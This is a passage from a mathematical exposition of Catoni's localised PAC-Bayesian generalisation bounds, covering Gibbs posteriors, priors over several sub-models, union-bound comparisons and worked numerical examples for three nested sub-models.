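E[π_exp(−βr)(r)] ≤ E[π_exp(−βr)(R)] ≤ E[π_exp(−βr)(r)] / (1 − 2β/N).

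When β is small compared with N, the average empirical risk of the Gibbs posterior is thus a close estimate of its average true risk, with no complexity term. With the fixed prior and λ = β, the multiplier is at most 1/(1 − β/(2N)), but K(π_exp(−βr), π)/β must be added to the empirical risk. Localisation removes that divergence but raises the multiplier to 1/(1 − 2β/N), because moving βρ(R) to the left-hand side reduces the coefficient of the risk.

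At N = 1,000 and β = 100, the two multipliers are 1.053 and 1.25. If the Gibbs posterior has an average empirical risk of 0.30, the localised bound is 0.375. The fixed-prior bound is tighter only if the average divergence from the prior is below 5.6. For a model like B, the divergence is more likely to be about 23, assuming the mean excess over the minimum empirical risk is d_e/β from β = 10 onwards.

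The simplifications that make such formulas readable can still cost more than localisation saves. Let R* be the lowest risk in the model and d the counterpart of the empirical dimension for the true risk, that is, the largest value over β of β[π_exp(−βR)(R) − R*]. Catoni deduces that for the best λ the Gibbs posterior satisfies

E[π_exp(−λr)(R)] ≤ R* + 4d/N + 2√( 2dR*/N + 4d²/N² ).

This bound has no log N term, so its rate is better than the one a fixed prior gives. At moderate sample sizes, however, the simplified formula can be looser. With d = 10, R* = 0.2 and N = 1,000, it gives 0.373, while the corresponding fixed-prior bound, including its logarithm, gives 0.348 at λ = 693. The localised inequality before simplification, with the true risk on the path and Φ kept exact, is tighter than both, giving 0.311 at λ = 693 and β = 95.

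### A guarantee for the user's own sample

Jensen's inequality controls the ratio of normalising constants only on average. A guarantee at confidence 1 − ε needs an exponential moment, and Catoni obtains one by changing the localised prior slightly. The exact calculation for one predictor also works with −β in place of λ, where it reads

E[exp{β[r(θ) − R⁺(θ)]}] = 1, with R⁺(θ) = Φ_{−β/N}(R(θ)) = (N/β) log(1 + (e^(β/N) − 1)R(θ)).

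The function R⁺ is a slightly enlarged risk. At N = 1,000 and β = 95, a risk of 0.200 becomes 0.208. The new localised prior is π̄ = π_exp(−βR⁺), and the expansion of the divergence keeps its form:

K(ρ, π̄) = K(ρ, π_exp(−βr)) + β[ρ(R⁺) − ρ(r)] + log V, where V = π[exp(−βR⁺)] / π[exp(−βr)].

The ratio V has mean at most 1. To see this, apply the duality lemma twice. For h = −βR⁺ the distribution π̄ attains the supremum, so log π[exp(−βR⁺)] = −βπ̄(R⁺) − K(π̄, π). For h = −βr the same distribution can only fall short of it, so log π[exp(−βr)] ≥ −βπ̄(r) − K(π̄, π). Subtracting gives log V ≤ βπ̄(r − R⁺). Since π̄ does not depend on the sample, Jensen's inequality and the calculation for one predictor yield

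E[V] ≤ E[exp{βπ̄(r − R⁺)}] ≤ π̄( E[exp{β(r − R⁺)}] ) ≤ 1.

This step is the reason for using R⁺. With R itself in the exponent, the last expectation would exceed 1.

By Markov's inequality, V ≤ 1/ε with probability at least 1 − ε. The divergence K(ρ, π̄) is never negative and Φ_{−β/N} is concave, so the expansion turns into a lower bound on the risk. For any β > 0 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − ε, every posterior ρ satisfies

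ρ(R) ≥ ( exp{ [βρ(r) − K(ρ, π_exp(−βr)) − log(1/ε)]/N } − 1 ) / ( e^(β/N) − 1 ).

The Gibbs posterior of sub-model B at β = 693 has zero divergence and a mean empirical risk of at least 0.20, so its true risk is at least 0.143 at 99 per cent confidence. Comparing this lower bound with the upper bound shows how loose the upper bound could be.

For the upper bound, use π̄ as the prior in the exponential inequality behind the fixed-prior bound:

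E[ exp sup over ρ { λ[ρ(Φ_{λ/N}(R)) − ρ(r)] − K(ρ, π̄) } ] ≤ 1.

An earlier version of the monograph, *PAC-Bayesian Inductive and Transductive Learning* (Catoni, 2006), omits the exponential from this inequality, as does equation (1.9) of the later text. This is an error, because the proof requires the exponential.

Call the random variable inside this expectation W. Both W and V have mean at most 1, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives E[√(WV)] ≤ √(E[W]E[V]) ≤ 1. The product is convenient because W contains −K(ρ, π̄), whose expansion includes −log V, while V contributes +log V. The unknown ratio cancels exactly, and what is left is

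E[ exp ½ sup over ρ { λρ(Φ_{λ/N}(R)) − βρ(R⁺) − (λ − β)ρ(r) − K(ρ, π_exp(−βr)) } ] ≤ 1.

A last use of Markov's inequality shows that, with probability at least 1 − ε, every posterior ρ satisfies

λΦ_{λ/N}(ρ(R)) − βΦ_{−β/N}(ρ(R)) ≤ B(ρ), where B(ρ) = (λ − β)ρ(r) + K(ρ, π_exp(−βr)) + 2 log(1/ε).

The factor ½ in the exponent doubles the confidence term, from 4.6 to 9.2 at ε = 0.01. Treating W and V separately, each with half the failure probability, would have been simpler but given a larger term, 2 log(2/ε), or 10.6.

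It remains to solve for ρ(R). Put α = 1 − e^(−λ/N) and γ = e^(β/N) − 1, where α has nothing to do with the ratio of the earlier grid. The left side is then −N log{(1 − αρ(R))(1 + γρ(R))}, and the inequality becomes quadratic in ρ(R):

(1 − αρ(R))(1 + γρ(R)) ≥ exp(−B(ρ)/N).

Its solution is Catoni's main localised bound for a single model. For 0 < γ < α < 1 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − ε, every posterior ρ satisfies

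ρ(R) ≤ [(α − γ)/(2αγ)] · ( √( 1 + 4αγ[1 − exp(−B(ρ)/N)]/(α − γ)² ) − 1 ) ≤ B(ρ)/(N(α − γ)).

The first expression is the non-linear form of the bound, and the second is the linear form. The user can compute both, since B(ρ) contains only the empirical risk, the prior and the posterior. To choose λ and β after seeing the sample, the user needs a grid of pairs and must divide ε among them, as with the single λ of the fixed-prior bound.

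Catoni also proves the lower and upper bounds for a single predictor drawn once from ρ and kept. These differ from the bounds on ρ(R) in the same way as with a fixed prior, except that the density of ρ is now taken with respect to π_exp(−βr).

Catoni reports that some statisticians have objected that the PAC-Bayesian approach does no more than a union bound, which adds up failure probabilities. They have a point about the fixed-prior bounds. One can code each real parameter as a binary number of finite precision, give every such number a positive prior weight, and use posteriors that put all their mass on a single predictor. An elementary union bound then gives the same guarantees. Catoni replies with the localised bounds, which a union bound alone could hardly produce. A union bound needs prior weights that the user can write down, but the weights of π̄ are unknown and disappear only through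 the cancellation of V.

### Where the logarithm goes

The quantity B(ρ) has a second form, which shows the effect on the path from prior to posterior. Expanding the divergence at two inverse temperatures, β and λ, gives

B(ρ) = K(ρ, π_exp(−λr)) + ∫_β^λ π_exp(−ξr)(r) dξ + 2 log(1/ε).

The best posterior is again the Gibbs distribution π_exp(−λr), for which the first term is zero. The integral is the one from the fixed-prior bound, except that it starts at β instead of 0. The mean empirical risk at ξ is again at most r* + d_e/ξ, and so

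∫_β^λ π_exp(−ξr)(r) dξ ≤ (λ − β)r* + d_e log(λ/β).

The fixed prior gave λr* + d_e log(eλ/d_e). The new logarithm depends only on the ratio λ/β, so it stays bounded as long as the ratio does. With d_e = 10, λ = 693 and β = 95, the complexity term falls from 52.4 to 19.8. If N grows from a thousand to a million and λ and β grow in proportion, the fixed-prior term rises to 121.5 while the localised term stays at 19.8.

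Raising β towards λ would shrink the logarithm further, towards zero. But it would also shrink α − γ, the coefficient that turns B(ρ) into a risk, and this coefficient must be positive for the bound to hold. A moderate ratio λ/β with λ small compared with N limits both the logarithm and the reduction in α − γ, but this requires a large sample.

### Sub-model B again

Catoni's numerical illustration uses the figures of sub-model B: d_e = 10, r* = 0.20, N = 1,000 and ε = 0.01. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.1 (λ = 693 and β = 95), B(ρ) is at most 119.6 + 19.8 + 9.2 = 148.6 for the Gibbs posterior. The linear form gives R ≤ 148.6/400 = 0.372, and the non-linear form gives R ≤ 0.332. The fixed-prior bound at the same λ, with B as the only model, is 0.355. Localisation therefore improves on the fixed-prior bound by 0.023, but only in the non-linear form.

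The next table builds up the two bounds one term at a time, using the exact formula in each column.

| Terms included | Fixed prior | Localised prior, non-linear form |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum empirical risk only | 0.259 | 0.272 |
| … and complexity | 0.348 | 0.313 |
| … and confidence | 0.355 | 0.332 |

The complexity term adds 0.089 to the fixed-prior bound and 0.041 to the localised one. Part of this saving is lost because the localised bound has a larger multiplier, which raises the bound for a model with no complexity from 0.259 to 0.272, and a doubled confidence term, which adds 0.018 instead of 0.008. Catoni remarks that better values of α and γ would not have lowered the localised bound much. The best pair gives about 0.328.

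For readers who want a simpler formula, Catoni sets λ = 2β and keeps only the linear form. For β below 0.48N, with probability at least 1 − ε, every posterior satisfies

ρ(R) ≤ [βρ(r) + K(ρ, π_exp(−βr)) + 2 log(1/ε)] / ( N[2 − e^(β/N) − e^(−2β/N)] ).

At β = 100 the guarantee for the Gibbs posterior π_exp(−200r) is 0.475, far worse than the fixed prior's 0.355. The minimum empirical risk contributes 0.263, complexity 0.091 and the confidence term 0.121. Because the denominator is only 76, each unit in the numerator adds 0.013 to the guarantee. No other choice of β brings it below 0.467. The simplified formula shows the structure of a localised bound, but its value is too loose to report with a thousand examples.

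### When localisation pays

Catoni expects localised bounds to replace the others only in favourable circumstances, presumably when the sample is large compared with the complexity of the model. Varying the sample size for sub-model B, with d_e = 10, r* = 0.20 and ε = 0.01 fixed, supports this view. The bounds below use the exact formulas with the best λ and β for each sample size. A user would have to guess these values in advance or accept a looser bound that holds over a grid of them.

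| Sample size N | Fixed prior | Localised prior | Reduction in the excess over 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.790 | 0.788 | below 1% |
| 200 | 0.537 | 0.508 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.355 | 0.328 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 0.250 | 0.237 | 26% |

With 50 examples, five per dimension, the two bounds are practically the same, and neither is useful. The localised bound becomes substantially tighter only when there are enough examples for the logarithm in the fixed-prior bound to be large.

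Localisation can also worsen the bound for a very simple model. With d_e = 1 and N = 1,000, the fixed prior gives 0.265 at best and the localised prior 0.271. The logarithm multiplies a dimension of only 1, so removing it lowers the bound by less than the second log(1/ε) and the larger multiplier raise it.

These drawbacks explain why Catoni's monograph starts by advising practitioners to try the simplest bounds first and only then check whether the refined ones bring an improvement. The refined bounds are better asymptotically but have looser constants. Whether a sample is small depends on the ratio of examples to parameters, and Catoni suspects that people who classify images, speech or DNA will often have small samples. For these cases the monograph turns to sharpened versions of Vapnik's inequality, since Catoni does not expect localised bounds to help much.

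Alquier treats localisation in the part of the tutorial on oracle inequalities, which compare the risk of a method with the best risk attainable in the class. Alquier gives up the tightest constants to make the main ideas visible and sends readers to Catoni's work for better ones. Alquier also writes that the machine-learning community still ignores many of the monograph's powerful techniques, and recalls rejecting conference papers that proved known results again or gave weaker bounds than existing ones. Constants matter little for showing how the risk falls as N grows, but they matter a great deal for a guarantee on a thousand examples, where sub-model B's localised bound ranges from 0.332 to 0.475 depending on which version of the same argument the user evaluates.

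## Several sub-models with a posterior over them

The localised bound of 0.332 for sub-model B holds only if B is the whole class. A user who also has A and C chooses among the three after seeing the sample, and the guarantee has to allow for that choice. Catoni lets the user draw a sub-model at random from a posterior distribution over them, and localises inside each sub-model but not across the family. This gives a partially localised bound, in which the penalty for each sub-model is proportional to its empirical dimension.

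### Why localising over the whole union fails

The simplest approach, applying the single-model bound to the union of the sub-models, can give a weak bound because localisation works well only when a small part of a class reaches a low empirical risk. In a nested family, where each sub-model contains the one before it, the minimum empirical risk cannot rise as the sub-models grow, so the largest sub-model (C in the running example) attains the lowest value even if it is far too large for the sample.

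At moderate inverse temperatures a different problem arises, which Catoni shows with an approximate calculation. Let π(m, ·) be the prior inside sub-model m, r*(m) the minimum empirical risk there, and Z_m(ξ) the average of exp(−ξr) under π(m, ·), which is the normalising constant of the sub-model's Gibbs distribution. Suppose that sub-model m has a dimension d_m such that the mean empirical risk under this Gibbs distribution is about r*(m) + d_m/ξ. The integral over temperature then gives

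−log Z_m(λ) ≈ λr*(m) + d_m log(eλ/d_m).

Now mix the priors with weights μ(m) and take the Gibbs distribution of the mixture at λ. Sub-model m receives a weight proportional to μ(m)Z_m(λ), and the mean empirical risk over the union is the average of r*(m) + d_m/λ under these weights. Catoni estimates it as

min over m of { r*(m) + (d_m/λ) log(eλ/d_m) + log(1/μ(m))/λ } + (1/λ) log Σ μ(m) exp{−d_m log(λ/d_m)}.

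(The monograph omits the factor 1/λ before the last logarithm.) Inside a single sub-model, the excess over r*(m) would be d_m/λ. In the mixture, the dimension is again multiplied by log(eλ/d_m), the factor that localisation was supposed to remove. The last term is negative, but it offsets only about as much as the penalty the simplest sub-models would incur. Catoni offers the calculation as an order-of-magnitude estimate, not a proof.

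The running example shows how the logarithm reappears. The table gives −log Z_m(ξ) at the localised bound's two inverse temperatures, β = 95 and λ = 693, assuming the approximation is exact. With equal prior weights, each sub-model's share of the Gibbs distribution on the union is proportional to exp(−entry).

| Inverse temperature ξ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 43.6 | 51.6 | 100.8 |
| 693 | 202.9 | 191.0 | 316.6 |

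At ξ = 693 almost all the weight is on B. At ξ = 95 almost all of it is on A, and B has about 1/3,000 of it. A has the smaller dimension, so a larger share of its prior lies close to its best predictor, and this outweighs B's fifty fewer errors until ξ reaches about 400. At ξ = 300, for instance, the mean empirical risk is 0.266 over the union and 0.233 within B.

The localised distribution at β = 95 therefore favours the wrong sub-model, A, so a posterior on B has an extra log 3,000, about 8.0, in its complexity term. This is the difference between B's term d_m log(eβ/d_m) and A's, 32.5 − 19.7, less the 4.8 that B gains from its lower empirical risk. The resulting bound is 0.347, which is better than the fixed prior's 0.357, but the improvement is less than half of what localisation achieves when B is the only model.

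### Priors and posteriors at two levels

Catoni keeps the choice of sub-model apart from the choice of predictor. Before seeing the sample, the user fixes the weights μ(m) over the sub-models and a prior π(m, ·) on each Θ_m. After seeing it, the user picks posterior weights ν(m) and, for every m, a posterior ρ(m, ·) on Θ_m. Both may depend on the sample in any way. To classify a new example, the user draws m from ν and then a predictor from ρ(m, ·). The error rate of this procedure is

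νρ(R) = Σ ν(m) · (average of R under ρ(m, ·)),

and νρ(r) is the same average of the empirical risk.

These distributions are defined on pairs (m, θ), not on predictors alone, so the sub-models may overlap. For example, a linear rule on four measurements also belongs to the sub-model of linear rules on forty-nine, but when paired with the smaller sub-model, it receives only that sub-model's penalty. Catoni assumed disjoint sub-models in the 2006 version but dropped this condition in the 2007 monograph.

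Localisation is done separately in each sub-model. The distribution π_exp(−βr)(m, ·) reweights π(m, ·) by exp(−βr) and normalises within Θ_m, so one sub-model does not affect how the distribution in another concentrates. The weights μ stay as the user fixed them.

### A second use of the duality lemma

The proof starts from the inequality behind the single-model bound. Put

U(θ) = λΦ_{λ/N}(R(θ)) − βR⁺(θ) − (λ − β)r(θ),

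where R⁺ = Φ_{−β/N}(R) is the slightly enlarged risk, and let S(m) be the largest value over all posteriors ρ on Θ_m of ρ(U) − K(ρ, π_exp(−βr)(m, ·)). The single-model argument, applied in sub-model m with the prior π(m, ·), shows that

E[exp(½S(m))] ≤ 1 for every m.

The weights μ do not depend on the sample, so one can average this inequality over m and exchange the two averages:

E[ Σ μ(m) exp(½S(m)) ] ≤ 1.

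The sum is an exponential average under μ, just as π[exp(h)] was an exponential average under the prior on predictors. The duality lemma therefore applies again, this time to distributions over the index m and with h = ½S:

log Σ μ(m) exp(½S(m)) = sup over ν of { ½ν(S) − K(ν, μ) }.

Substituting the definition of S(m) gives

E[ exp ½ sup over ν and ρ { νρ(U) − ν[K(ρ, π_exp(−βr))] − 2K(ν, μ) } ] ≤ 1,

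where ν[K(ρ, π_exp(−βr))] is the average under ν of the divergences inside the sub-models. Markov's inequality and the convexity of the function λΦ_{λ/N} − βΦ_{−β/N} complete the proof of Catoni's Theorem 1.3.10. For any 0 < β < λ fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − ε, all posterior weights ν and all posteriors ρ satisfy

λΦ_{λ/N}(νρ(R)) − βΦ_{−β/N}(νρ(R)) ≤ B₁(ν, ρ),

where B₁(ν, ρ) = (λ − β)νρ(r) + ν[K(ρ, π_exp(−βr))] + 2K(ν, μ) + 2 log(1/ε).

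The left side is the same function of the risk as in the single-model bound. The non-linear and linear forms of that bound therefore also hold here under the same condition on λ and β, with ρ(R) replaced by νρ(R) and B(ρ) by B₁.

### The terms of B₁

The term (λ − β)νρ(r) measures the fit to the sample, averaged over the random choice of sub-model and predictor. The next term measures the complexity within each sub-model. It compares each posterior ρ(m, ·) with the Gibbs distribution of the same sub-model, and each sub-model contributes in proportion to its posterior weight. If ν gives C no weight, C's fifty effective parameters do not affect the bound.

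The bound includes the term 2K(ν, μ) because the weights may depend on the sample. If the user selects a single sub-model m, this term equals 2 log(1/μ(m)), twice the corresponding term for a fixed prior. The factor 2 appears because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality leaves a factor ½ in front of S(m) but not in front of K(ν, μ). The same step doubles the confidence term.

The factor 2 on K(ν, μ) also has a less formal explanation. The single-model bound depends on two random quantities, W for the gap between the risks and V for the unknown prior. With several sub-models, each m has its own W and V, and the user picks m after seeing the sample. W and V therefore each need a bound that remains valid after this choice, and each bound adds K(ν, μ). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality slightly reduces the confidence term, as before, but does not remove the factor 2.

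### The best weights over the sub-models

For given λ and β the user can find the ν and ρ that minimise B₁. Inside each sub-model the single-model argument still applies:

(λ − β)ρ(r) + K(ρ, π_exp(−βr)) = K(ρ, π_exp(−λr)) + I(m), with I(m) = ∫_β^λ π_exp(−ξr)(m, r) dξ.

Here π_exp(−ξr)(m, r) is the mean empirical risk under the Gibbs distribution of sub-model m at inverse temperature ξ. The best posterior in each sub-model is the Gibbs distribution π_exp(−λr)(m, ·). With this posterior, the sub-model's score is I(m), and lower scores are better.

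It remains to minimise ν(I) + 2K(ν, μ), which is twice the sum ν(I/2) + K(ν, μ). By the duality lemma with h = −I/2, the minimiser is the Gibbs distribution over sub-models with weights proportional to μ(m) exp(−I(m)/2). Since I(m) = log[Z_m(β)/Z_m(λ)], these weights are

ν̂(m) proportional to μ(m) · √( Z_m(λ)/Z_m(β) ).

The ratio under the root is the average of exp(−(λ − β)r) under π_exp(−βr)(m, ·). It is large when this distribution, which concentrates on the sub-model's good predictors, makes few errors. Bayesian model comparison would use Z_m(λ) alone, which penalises a sub-model for all the poor predictors in its original prior. Dividing by Z_m(β) removes most of that penalty. The square root comes from the factor 2 in front of K(ν, μ), and it makes the weights differ less between sub-models than the ratio itself would.

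With these choices the bound becomes

B₁ = −2 log Σ μ(m) exp(−I(m)/2) + 2 log(1/ε).

The first term is a soft minimum of the scores. It is never larger than I(m) + 2 log(1/μ(m)) for any m, because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as each of them. The empirical dimension d_e(m) limits the score, as in the single-model case, by (λ − β)r*(m) + d_e(m) log(λ/β). Together these facts give, for a countable family,

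B₁ ≤ min over m of { (λ − β)r*(m) + d_e(m) log(λ/β) − 2 log(εμ(m)) }.

Each sub-model has a penalty linear in its own empirical dimension, which localisation over the whole union did not achieve. The multiplier, log(λ/β), depends only on the ratio of the two inverse temperatures. The user does not need to know in advance which sub-model attains the minimum.

For a reported guarantee, computing the scores is better than computing the dimensions. Catoni points out that Monte Carlo methods from Bayesian statistics can sample from Gibbs posteriors. With these samples, a user can estimate the mean empirical risk at several inverse temperatures ξ between β and λ and approximate its integral over that range. The mean falls as ξ rises, so using its value at the start of each step overestimates the integral, which keeps the bound valid apart from sampling error. If B's mean empirical risk is 0.20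 + 10/ξ, using ten steps of equal ratio between 95 and 693 raises the complexity part of its score from 19.8 to 21.9.

### The three sub-models again

Setting α = 0.5 and γ = 0.1 gives λ = 693 and β = 95. The factor λ − β is then 597.8, log(λ/β) is 1.984, and the divisor in the linear form, N(α − γ), is 400. Equal prior weights add 2 log 3 = 2.2, and 99 per cent confidence adds 2 log 100 = 9.2. The table compares the bound for each choice of sub-model with the fixed-prior bound at λ = 693.

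| Sub-model | (λ − β)r* | d_e log(λ/β) | Choice and confidence | Localised, linear form | Localised, non-linear form | Fixed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 149.5 | 9.9 | 11.4 | 0.427 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| B | 119.6 | 19.8 | 11.4 | 0.377 | 0.336 | 0.357 |
| C | 116.6 | 99.2 | 11.4 | 0.568 | 0.479 | 0.551 |

B has the lowest bound in every column. Choosing among three sub-models raises its localised bound only from 0.332 to 0.336. The improvement over the fixed prior is largest for C, whose complexity term falls from 181.5 to 99.2, and almost zero for A, the simplest of the three. These values of α and γ also suit A badly. With α = 0.45 and γ = 0.05 its bound is 0.365, and B's is 0.334.

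Under the linear penalty, each extra unit of empirical dimension must reduce empirical risk by log(λ/β)/(λ − β), which is 3.3 errors in a thousand, to be worth adding. Going from A to B adds five units, a penalty equivalent to 17 errors, and removes 50 errors, whereas going from B to C adds forty units, a penalty equivalent to 133 errors, and removes five.

With the fixed prior, the same steps raise the bound by as much as 33 and 186 extra errors would. The difference can change which sub-model the user selects. Suppose B made 220 errors instead of 200. The fixed-prior bound would then be 0.380 for B and 0.377 for A, so the user would choose A. The localised bound would be 0.359 for B and 0.375 for A, so the user would choose B.

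The gap between the two rates widens as the sample grows. With a million examples, and λ and β a thousand times larger, the penalty for moving from A to B is still 17 errors with localisation, but it is 83 errors with the fixed prior because the logarithm in that penalty keeps growing.

The best weights ν̂ barely differ from selecting B. If the scores equal the limits in the table, they are 159.4 for A, 139.4 for B and 215.8 for C. Half the difference between A and B is 10.0, so A receives a weight of about 0.00005, C almost none and B about 0.99995. The soft minimum lowers B₁ by only 0.0001 compared with selecting B.

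The results above assume that the user fixed λ and β in advance, and Theorem 1.3.10 uses the same pair for every sub-model. Splitting the failure probability equally over a grid of 25 pairs would add 2 log 25 = 6.4 to B₁. If the grid contains the pair used here, B's bound is at most 0.349. The fixed-prior bound with its own grid was about 0.370, so most of the improvement remains.

### What a union bound over the sub-models already gives

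Alquier introduces PAC-Bayesian bounds as a generalisation of the union bound. Catoni's reply to the objection that they are nothing more rests on the localised prior inside a single model. For the choice among sub-models the objection has more force. The user can apply the single-model localised theorem to each sub-model with failure probability εμ(m). With probability at least 1 − ε, all these inequalities hold together, and sub-model m has the guarantee of the single-model bound with

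(λ − β)ρ(r) + K(ρ, π_exp(−βr)) + 2 log(1/(εμ(m))).

This equals B₁ when ν puts all its weight on m. A user who selects one sub-model and reports its bound therefore gains nothing from Theorem 1.3.10. Catoni calls the union bound the most straightforward way to get a partially localised result.

The posterior over sub-models makes a difference when the user spreads the choice. Averaging the union-bound guarantees under ν gives a price of 2Σ ν(m) log(1/μ(m)). This sum can be split as

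Σ ν(m) log(1/μ(m)) = K(ν, μ) + H(ν), where H(ν) = −Σ ν(m) log ν(m)

is the entropy of the weights, a measure of how widely they spread. Theorem 1.3.10 charges only 2K(ν, μ), so it improves on the union bound by exactly twice the entropy. The saving is zero for a single selected sub-model and at most 2 log M for M sub-models. For ν̂ in the running example the entropy is about 0.0005.

Suppose that a family contains a thousand equally weighted sub-models, all with the same figures as B. Selecting one of them adds a penalty of 2 log 1,000 = 13.8 and gives a bound of 0.359. Drawing one uniformly at random adds no penalty, because ν = μ, and the bound returns to 0.332. The average empirical risk is the same in both cases, and the bound for the random draw is lower only because that choice depends less on the sample.

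The theorem also covers continuous families of sub-models, which a union bound cannot handle. Catoni lets the index m range over any measurable space, so m could be a real number such as the scale of a prior. The union bound's penalty is then infinite, as it is for continuous classes of predictors, but a posterior spread over an interval of values still has a finite divergence K(ν, μ).

Neither route removes the penalty for selecting one good sub-model from a large family, and localisation doubles it. A user with forty-nine measurements who tries the linear rules on every set of four has 211,876 sub-models to choose from. With equal weights the doubled penalty is 2 ln 211,876 ≈ 24.5, more than the complexity term of 19.8 for a sub-model like B. If one set has B's figures and the others are clearly worse, the localised bound for it is 0.379, while the fixed-prior bound, which includes the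 penalty only once, is 0.375. At these values of λ and β the two bounds are equal for a family of about 33,000 equally weighted sub-models, and beyond that size partial localisation is worse than none. Unequal weights help only if the user can guess beforehand which measurements matter.

The number of sub-models matters less when few of them are complex. If there is one sub-model for each dimension d = 1, 2, 3, …, the weights μ = 1/(d(d + 1)) sum to 1, and the penalty 2 log(d(d + 1)) grows much more slowly than the complexity term d log(λ/β). For d = 50, the penalty is 15.7 and the complexity term is 99.2.

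According to Alquier, selecting the sub-model with the smallest bound is not always optimal. Each bound has to cover a whole risk, but the choice depends only on the differences between risks. Catoni therefore also studies selection rules based on relative bounds, which limit those differences directly. Alquier extended one of these rules from classification to general losses in the 2008 paper.

### One sub-model and one predictor, drawn once

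As with a single model, the user may prefer to draw one pair (m̂, θ̂) and keep it for all examples. Catoni covers this case in Theorem 1.3.11, which has no counterpart in the 2006 version.

The proof returns to the averaged inequality before the second use of duality. By the duality lemma, exp(S(m)) is the average of exp(U) under π_exp(−βr)(m, ·), so the inequality states that the μ-average of the square root of this quantity has mean at most 1. Replacing μ with ν introduces the factor dμ/dν. Moving this factor inside the square root squares it, which is why the logarithm of dν/dμ appears with a coefficient of 2. Replacing π_exp(−βr) with ρ introduces a density that is already inside the root and needs no such coefficient. Since the square root is concave, one can take the average over ρ outside it without breaking the inequality. The result is

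E νρ[ exp ½{ U(θ) − 2 log(dν/dμ)(m) − log(dρ/dπ_exp(−βr))(m, θ) } ] ≤ 1.

Markov's inequality then applies to the sample and the draw together. For β < λ fixed in advance and any single rule that determines ν and ρ from the sample, with probability at least 1 − ε over the sample and the draw,

λΦ_{λ/N}(R(θ̂)) − βΦ_{−β/N}(R(θ̂)) ≤ (λ − β)r(θ̂) + 2 log(dν/dμ)(m̂) + log(dρ/dπ_exp(−βr))(m̂, θ̂) + 2 log(1/ε).

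The right side is B₁ with each average replaced by the value at the drawn pair, and the same quadratic formula converts it into a bound on R(θ̂). As with the earlier single-draw results, the guarantee covers only one rule for choosing ν and ρ, so a user who tries several rules and keeps the most favourable one needs a further union bound.

For the Gibbs choices the right side does not depend on the draw. If ρ(m, ·) is π_exp(−λr)(m, ·), then log(dρ/dπ_exp(−βr)) equals I(m) − (λ − β)r(θ), and the empirical risk of the drawn predictor cancels. A draw with ten fewer errors lowers the first term by 6.0 and raises the log-density by the same amount. If the weights are ν̂, then 2 log(dν̂/dμ)(m) equals −I(m) − 2 log Σ μ(k) exp(−I(k)/2), where the sum runs over all sub-models k, and the score of the drawn sub-model cancels too. What remains is

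−2 log Σ μ(m) exp(−I(m)/2) + 2 log(1/ε),

the same number as in the bound on νρ(R). (The monograph prints a plus sign before the first logarithm. The 2006 version has the same slip in the bound on νρ(R), which Catoni corrected in 2007.)

In the running example, the user can therefore report R(θ̂) ≤ 0.336 before looking at which pair came up, with 99 per cent probability over the sample and the draw. The same figure would apply if the draw gave A or even C, for which 0.336 may well be false. Such draws have a probability of about 0.00005, which is included in the one per cent failure probability. The guarantee covers only the first draw, so it would not apply if the user redrew until a preferred sub-model appeared.

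## Localising the weights over the sub-models

In the partially localised bound, the penalty for selecting sub-model m, 2 log(1/μ(m)), depends only on the prior weight, so it is the same whether the other sub-models are poor or competitive. With 1,000 equally weighted sub-models, the penalty raises the bound for B from 0.332 to 0.359.

Similar penalties appear throughout model selection. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) describes a rule that adds √(log(1/μ(m))/(2N)) to the guaranteed risk of each model class. The added term is 0.059 for 1,000 equally weighted classes and 1,000 examples. *Graph-Guided Bayesian Factor Analysis* (2026), on models that explain many correlated variables by a few hidden factors, bounds the risk of the selected model by the sum of a figure for any model that the search visits, the logarithm of the number of candidates, and a confidence term.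 Catoni also localises the weights over the sub-models, which reduces the penalty for poor candidates. This is called two-step localisation.

### A prior over sub-models built from the true risk

The best posterior weights in the partially localised bound are proportional to μ(m) exp(−I(m)/2), where the score I(m) is the integral of the mean empirical risk from β to λ. As with the prior over predictors, Catoni keeps this form but builds the new prior weights from the true risk:

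μ̄(m) proportional to μ(m) exp(−τJ(m)), with J(m) = ∫_{β⁻}^λ π_exp(−αR⁺)(m, R⁺) dα.

Here τ is a positive number that sets the strength of the localisation, and β⁻ is a value slightly below β. The function R⁺ = Φ_{−η/N}(R) is the enlarged risk from the single-model proof, now with a parameter η of its own. (The monograph's definition has a stray minus sign, which would favour the worst sub-models.)

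If sub-model m has lowest risk R*(m) and dimension d(m), then J(m) is roughly (λ − β⁻)R*(m) + d(m) log(λ/β⁻). The weight μ̄(m) therefore falls exponentially with the sub-model's lowest risk plus a penalty for its dimension. Like the localised prior inside a sub-model, μ̄ is unknown but is a valid prior, so it can replace μ in the partially localised bound. The term 2K(ν, μ) then becomes 2K(ν, μ̄), which still has to be bounded by something the user can compute.

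### Removing the unknown weights

From the definition of μ̄,

K(ν, μ̄) = K(ν, μ) − K(μ̄, μ) + τ[ν(J) − μ̄(J)].

An upper bound therefore requires an upper limit on ν(J) and a lower limit on μ̄(J). For the upper limit, Catoni defines

G_η(x) = −N log{1 − (x/η)(e^(η/N) − 1)},

which is at least x, and sets λ⁺ = G_η(λ). The exponential moment inequality at inverse temperature λ⁺, with π_exp(−λR⁺) as the prior inside each sub-model, contains the unknown quantity λ⁺Φ_{λ⁺/N}(R) − λR⁺. As a function of R this is convex, and it is zero with zero slope at R = 0, which is the reason for choosing λ⁺ in this way. It is therefore never negative, and the inequality remains true without it. A second exponential inequality, at −η, controls the normalising constant at β⁻. Together they give Theorem 1.3.12: with probability at least 1 − ε, for every ν,

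ν(J) ≤ ν[ ∫_{β⁻}^{λ⁺} π_exp(−αr)(m, r) dα ] + (1 + β⁻/η)[K(ν, μ̄) + log(2/ε)].

The proof does not require β⁻ to be smaller than λ. Exchanging the two therefore turns the upper limit into a lower one, which is Corollary 1.3.13. For ν = μ̄ the divergence vanishes, and with β⁻ chosen so that G_η(β⁻) = β, the lower limit is

μ̄(J) ≥ μ̄(I) − (1 + λ/η) log(3/ε).

After substitution, K(ν, μ̄) appears on both sides, and one can solve for it if τ(1 + β⁻/η) is below 1. The unknown μ̄ survives only in −τμ̄(I) − K(μ̄, μ), which by the duality lemma is at most log μ[exp(−τI)]. The result is Theorem 1.3.14:

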